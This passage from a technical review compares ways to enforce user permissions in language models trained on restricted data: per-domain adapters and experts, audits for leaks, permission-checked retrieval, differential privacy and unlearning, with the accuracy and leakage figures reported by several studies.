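AdapterSwap converts the query into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, compresses them, and estimates how well the result fits samples from each domain. It then uses the best-fitting permitted adapter. When all adapters were permitted, it picked the right one for 69–81% of test documents, depending on the base model. Fleshman and colleagues fitted the compression step to labelled samples from every domain, so restricted text could slightly affect the ranking of the permitted adapters.

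Tiwari and colleagues compare the query only with domains the user may access. For each permitted domain n, they calculate

> score(n) = similarity of the query to domain n + λ × domain n's share of the permitted training examples

and use the three adapters with the highest scores. The λ term favours domains with more data, whose adapters tend to be better trained. Each adapter predicts the next token, and the system averages the predictions, giving more weight to adapters that predicted the preceding text well. A faster version of the router groups similar domains in advance. Those groups depend on all the domains, including forbidden ones, which seems to leave a small gap in the strict guarantee.

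Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, choose the adapter based only on the user's permissions. They don't estimate relevance, so there is no router that could leak.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, use much larger removable parts. Each layer of their model contains a public expert and several private ones, each of which is a small network, and a router selects four experts for every token. If x is the token's internal state, the layer's output is

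> y = Σᵢ softmax(rᵢ · x) × Mᵢ(x)

summed over the selected experts. Here Mᵢ is expert i, rᵢ is a list of numbers that represents its domain, and the softmax turns the scores rᵢ · x into positive weights. Each data owner trains Mᵢ and rᵢ on their own files, next to a frozen copy of the public expert. This keeps the experts compatible even though nobody trains them together. To withdraw a domain, the operator deletes its expert and its rᵢ.

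An optional step retunes all the rᵢ together on public documents that resemble the owners' private data. In the largest test, it raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. But the private data determines which public documents the step uses, so deleting an expert afterwards no longer removes every trace of its data. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to build a model together without sharing their files. To use it for access control, an operator would have to switch off the experts that each user isn't allowed to use.

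### What separation costs in accuracy

Tiwari and colleagues and Shi and colleagues compared their designs with a model trained on all the data without restrictions. The first two rows of the table come from Tiwari and colleagues, and the third from a four-expert version of FlexOlmo:

| Test | Public data only | Separate parts, all permitted | One unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit text, reduction in perplexity | 0% | 38% | 48% |
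| Program code, reduction in perplexity | 0% | 44–62% | About 75% |
| 24 benchmark tasks, average score | 36.9 | 47.8 | 46.3 or 51.5 |

The unrestricted model in the last row scored 46.3 with the same amount of training computation as FlexOlmo and 51.5 with twice as much. Separation therefore costs some accuracy but keeps most of the benefit of the restricted data. (The FlexOlmo abstract reports a 41% improvement over the public model, but the averages in this test rise by only 30%.)

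These figures are for users with access to everything. For users with access to a single Reddit forum, Tiwari and colleagues found that perplexity fell by only 11.5% on average, mainly because most of the test text came from other forums. Their system added at most 1.9% to response times, but it did so by running three adapters in parallel on three graphics processors.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rigidly dividing a model's parameters is impractical because restricted knowledge can't be cleanly separated from general ability. It proposes adjusting the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions instead. The objection is strong against dividing up a model that has already learned everything, but weaker against adapters, which keep the training data apart from the start. Adjusting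 the activity leaves the restricted knowledge in the shared weights, so a failed adjustment could expose it.

### Checking for leaks

Fleshman and colleagues tested AdapterSwap by giving it the first half of documents from its training data and measuring the perplexity of the second half. With access to the right adapter, perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2, depending on the base model. When they blocked that adapter, perplexity rose to between 15.2 and 68.0, so the model lost most of its ability to complete the documents for users without access. But perplexity is an average, so it could hide a few names or numbers that the model still predicts well.

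Jayaraman and colleagues propose two measures for auditors. The utility gap index is the difference in answer quality on a domain's questions between loading that domain's adapter and loading another's. For the domain distinguishability index, the auditor uses membership inference, with one domain's adapter loaded, to try to tell that domain's training records from another's. Across four datasets, two models and five attacks, the average AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00, which the researchers interpret as almost perfect separation.

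Such a score shows that switching adapters has a large effect, but it could miss a partial leak. Suppose someone accidentally includes a tenth of the legal department's files in the sales adapter's training data. With the sales adapter loaded, a perfect attack could still distinguish the sales records from the other nine-tenths of the legal files and would have to guess on the rest. The AUC would be

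> 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

which is within the range that Jayaraman and colleagues found for correctly separated adapters. An auditor should therefore also plant canaries in each domain and measure their exposure through every other domain's adapter.

A high score also means that people allowed to use an adapter can tell which records it was trained on. *PermDoRA* (2026), which tests another adapter design, reports a much lower average AUC of 0.65 across three domains, but still describes this as a lasting behavioural signature of each domain. If a domain's access rule lets everyone who can use the adapter also read every file it was trained on, the signature reveals nothing they aren't allowed to see.

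FlexOlmo's data owners have more reason to worry about extraction, because they share their experts' weights. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and sampled ten continuations for each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.7%, or about 70 documents, with the maths expert included, and 0.1% for a public model that had never seen the data. A model trained on public data and then only on the maths data reached 1.6%. A rate of 0.7% may be acceptable for maths problems but not for medical records.

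### Users with several clearances

A user with access to two domains needs information from both, but separately trained adapters often interfere with each other when combined, because each corrects the same base weights independently. Simply averaging two corrections halves each one and mixes in changes meant for different text.

Fleshman and colleagues saw severe interference when they combined adapters. With Llama 2, perplexity rose from 2.4 with the best adapter to 19.5 with the best two and 25.8 with the best three. With Gemma, it rose from 3.1 to 588 with two and 1,456 with three. The test favoured a single adapter because each document came from only one domain, but perplexities that high mean the combined Gemma model had practically stopped working.

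Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways of serving a user with two clearances. The software can run both adapters and average their internal activity, merge their weights in advance, or use a new adapter trained on both domains together. The table shows the utility gap for Llama 3.1 8B, measured by how often the model gave exactly the right answer:

| Dataset | Run both adapters | Merge their weights | Train one adapter on both domains |
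|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The jointly trained adapter had the largest gap on every dataset. It also held up when the user had access to more than four domains, while running separate adapters side by side failed catastrophically beyond two. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a gap above 0.2 is enough to conclude that access control works. Six of the eight results for combined adapters are 0.2 or lower, even though the software never loaded a forbidden adapter. A small gap can therefore result from bad answers in permitted domains rather than a leak of restricted information.

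Joint training brings back the problem of too many combinations. Real organisations probably use only a small fraction of them, since most employees belong to one of a few standard groups. Exceptions are harder to handle, because an employee who joins one extra project may need an adapter that nobody else uses.

In Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit test, combining the adapters' outputs reduced perplexity by up to 38%, compared with 29% for merging their weights. *AC-LoRA* also combines the responses of several permitted adapters, weighting each one by how similar its documents are to the question.

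Combined outputs can also be used to suppress secrets. Segal and colleagues (2025), in *DOMBA*, train two models on documents with different access levels and combine their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower probability, such as the harmonic mean:

> combined probability ∝ 2pq / (p + q)

If one model has memorised a client's name and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the other gives it 0.001, the harmonic mean is about 0.002. The combined model keeps general knowledge because both models have learned it, but it would also keep a secret that appears in both models' training data. Users entitled to a secret that only one model has learned can't get it from the combined model.

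### Retrieving documents under the user's permissions

A company can also leave its restricted files out of training and let the model look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. If D_u is the set of documents that user u may open, then

> answer = model(question, best matches in D_u)

Ordinary access rules work again because the restricted text stays out of the weights and the software can check permission for each document when a request is made. When an employee leaves a project, the software can exclude the project's files from that person's next search without retraining the model, and a log can show which documents were used for an answer.

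Tiwari and colleagues accept that existing access control can largely protect retrieved text, but argue that fine-tuning is still better for teaching a model specialist terms or a particular writing style, and that long prompts make every answer more expensive. Fleshman and colleagues' adapters covered an average of more than 50 million tokens each. Even a million-token prompt would hold only a fiftieth of that, so the quality of the answer depends heavily on which text the search finds.

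Retrieval also makes existing mistakes in permissions more harmful. A pay spreadsheet that everyone can open may go unnoticed for years in an obscure folder, but an assistant will find it as soon as someone asks about salaries. An assistant can also reveal files to people who have just lost access to them if the search index keeps its own copy of the permissions and updates it only once a day.

The search can leak information even when every permission is correct. If the software picks the ten best matches from all documents and then removes the forbidden ones, a user who receives three results learns that seven restricted documents matched the question. The software should therefore apply permissions before ranking. Many search engines also give more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, for example with

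> weight = log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that appears in ten of them has a weight of 6.9. If 990 restricted documents also contain it, the weight falls to 2.3, which may change the order of the documents that an uncleared user sees. To prevent this, the search engine has to calculate the weights separately for each set of permissions.

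The answer needs a label as well, because it may contain text from every passage the model read. If an assistant posts a summary in a shared channel, it should use only documents that everyone in the channel is allowed to read. Retrieval also doesn't stop a user from combining permitted documents to reach a sensitive conclusion. Caches and conversation memory must also be kept separate between security domains.

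Retrieval restores access rules only if restricted files are kept out of the training data. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, a US Army programme manager, describes a system that fine-tunes a model on classified documents in a network with no outside connection, then requires the model to find and cite documents for every answer. Retrieval should make the answers more reliable, but the classified text is still in the weights. The isolated network protects that text from outsiders but doesn't protect it from colleagues with different clearances.

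### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whoever asks. The strength of the limit depends on the privacy budget ε and the small allowance for failure δ. The standard method, called DP-SGD, enforces the limit by changing each training step:

1. Pick a random batch of examples and calculate the gradient g of each example separately.
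2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C: clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g).
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to each number in the total.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the weights.
5. Keep account of the privacy spent over all steps, which gives the final ε and δ.

If C is 1, clipping reduces a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping prevents an unusual record from having an unusually large effect, and the noise helps hide whether the record had any effect.

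The amount of noise doesn't grow with the batch, so developers use very large batches to make the noise relatively small. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained with differential privacy. Each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In total, the model trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion.

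The privacy guarantee for VaultGemma is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3, which has the same size, and the much older GPT-2, both trained without differential privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
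| Social IQa (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The model trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge, which requires remembering specific facts. Part of the difference may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. Google's researchers estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

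They also ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples. VaultGemma never produced the right continuation, even approximately, while all the ordinary Gemma models had some detectable memorisation. The test can't detect facts restated in other words.

The guarantee is much weaker for information repeated in many records. If ten sequences contain the same secret, removing them one at a time applies the limit ten times. Leaving out δ for simplicity,

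> P(with 10) ≤ e² × P(with 9) ≤ e⁴ × P(with 8) ≤ … ≤ e²⁰ × P(with none)

For k records, ε therefore becomes k × ε, so an ε of 2 becomes 20 for ten records. A single record can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, but ten records can make it up to 485 million times as likely. δ also grows, from about one in ten billion to about 0.8%. These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller. But repetition is common even in VaultGemma's own data. The sampling process could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate record.

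Protecting a whole security domain with differential privacy is harder still. The smallest domains that Tiwari and colleagues describe contain about 3,000 examples. Limiting a domain of that size to an ε of 2 would require an ε of about 0.0007 for each example, and the model could then learn almost nothing from the domain. This would also keep the information from people who are entitled to it. Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy as access control because it only makes a leak less likely.

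Differential privacy is more useful when each person is effectively a separate domain. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't train an adapter for each one. It can instead use differential privacy to limit what a shared model learns from any one user, if it counts all of that user's data as a single record. Data owners can also combine differential privacy with separate model parts, as Shi and colleagues recommend for FlexOlmo experts trained on sensitive data.

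### Removing information afterwards

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable way is to retrain it without that data, which takes much less computation if the data affected only one adapter. When Fleshman and colleagues retrained AdapterSwap's adapters without certain documents, perplexity on those documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole dataset again.

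This removes everything the adapter learned from the document, but the same information may be in another domain's files or in the base model. The operator also has to replace every merged or jointly trained adapter that used the document. With ten domains and an adapter for every combination, each domain contributes to 512 of the 1,023 adapters.

If the information is in the main weights, retraining may be too expensive. Developers can instead use approximate unlearning, which continues training the existing model. One simple version minimises

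> loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. This can work well against a test that uses the original wording, while the model still answers a differently worded question. Fleshman and colleagues say that methods for editing knowledge in the weights can't guarantee the complete removal of any particular training example.

Information that a model has stopped producing can also come back. In the experiment Cooper described in 2026, further fine-tuning made ChatGPT reproduce parts of newspaper articles. This shows that the absence of information from a model's answers is weak evidence that it has left the model's weights. The experiment did not test a method designed to unlearn confidential text, so it doesn't show how often such methods fail.

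A developer can test for leftover information in a similar way to a leftover backdoor. Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn 100 facts about a project. The developer fine-tunes it briefly on 20 of them and asks about the other 80, then repeats the test on a model that never saw the project's files. If the first model answers 40 correctly and the second only two, most of those 40 facts were probably still in the weights. If both do equally badly, the facts are more likely to be gone, though a stronger attempt might still recover some of them.

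### Comparing the designs

An organisation can combine several of these designs, for example by using retrieval for confidential facts, adapters for each department's terminology and style, and differential privacy for adapters trained on personal records. But if it trains an adapter on the confidential documents, the permission checks in retrieval no longer protect those documents from people who can use that adapter.

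| Design | Guarantee | Main cost | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per domain | Other domains' files have no effect on the weights | Duplicated models and no shared learning | Restricted data in the starting model, or access to the wrong model |
| Adapter or expert per domain | Forbidden files have no effect on the answer, if base and router are clean | Some accuracy, and interference when users have several clearances | Routers fitted to all domains, and wrongly loaded adapters |
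| Jointly trained adapter per combination of clearances | Same as for one adapter per domain | Up to 2^m − 1 adapters, many of which need retraining after a deletion | Sensitive conclusions from permitted files |
| Permission-checked retrieval | Only permitted documents enter the prompt | Longer prompts and dependence on search quality | Wrong permissions, search rankings, caches and shared answers |
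| Differential privacy | Limited influence of each record | Accuracy and computation | Facts repeated in many records |
| Retraining without the data | The deleted records no longer affect the retrained weights | Computation, especially for a base model | Copies in other records or adapters |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually none | Less computation than retraining, but possible damage to other abilities | Information that rewording or further training brings back |
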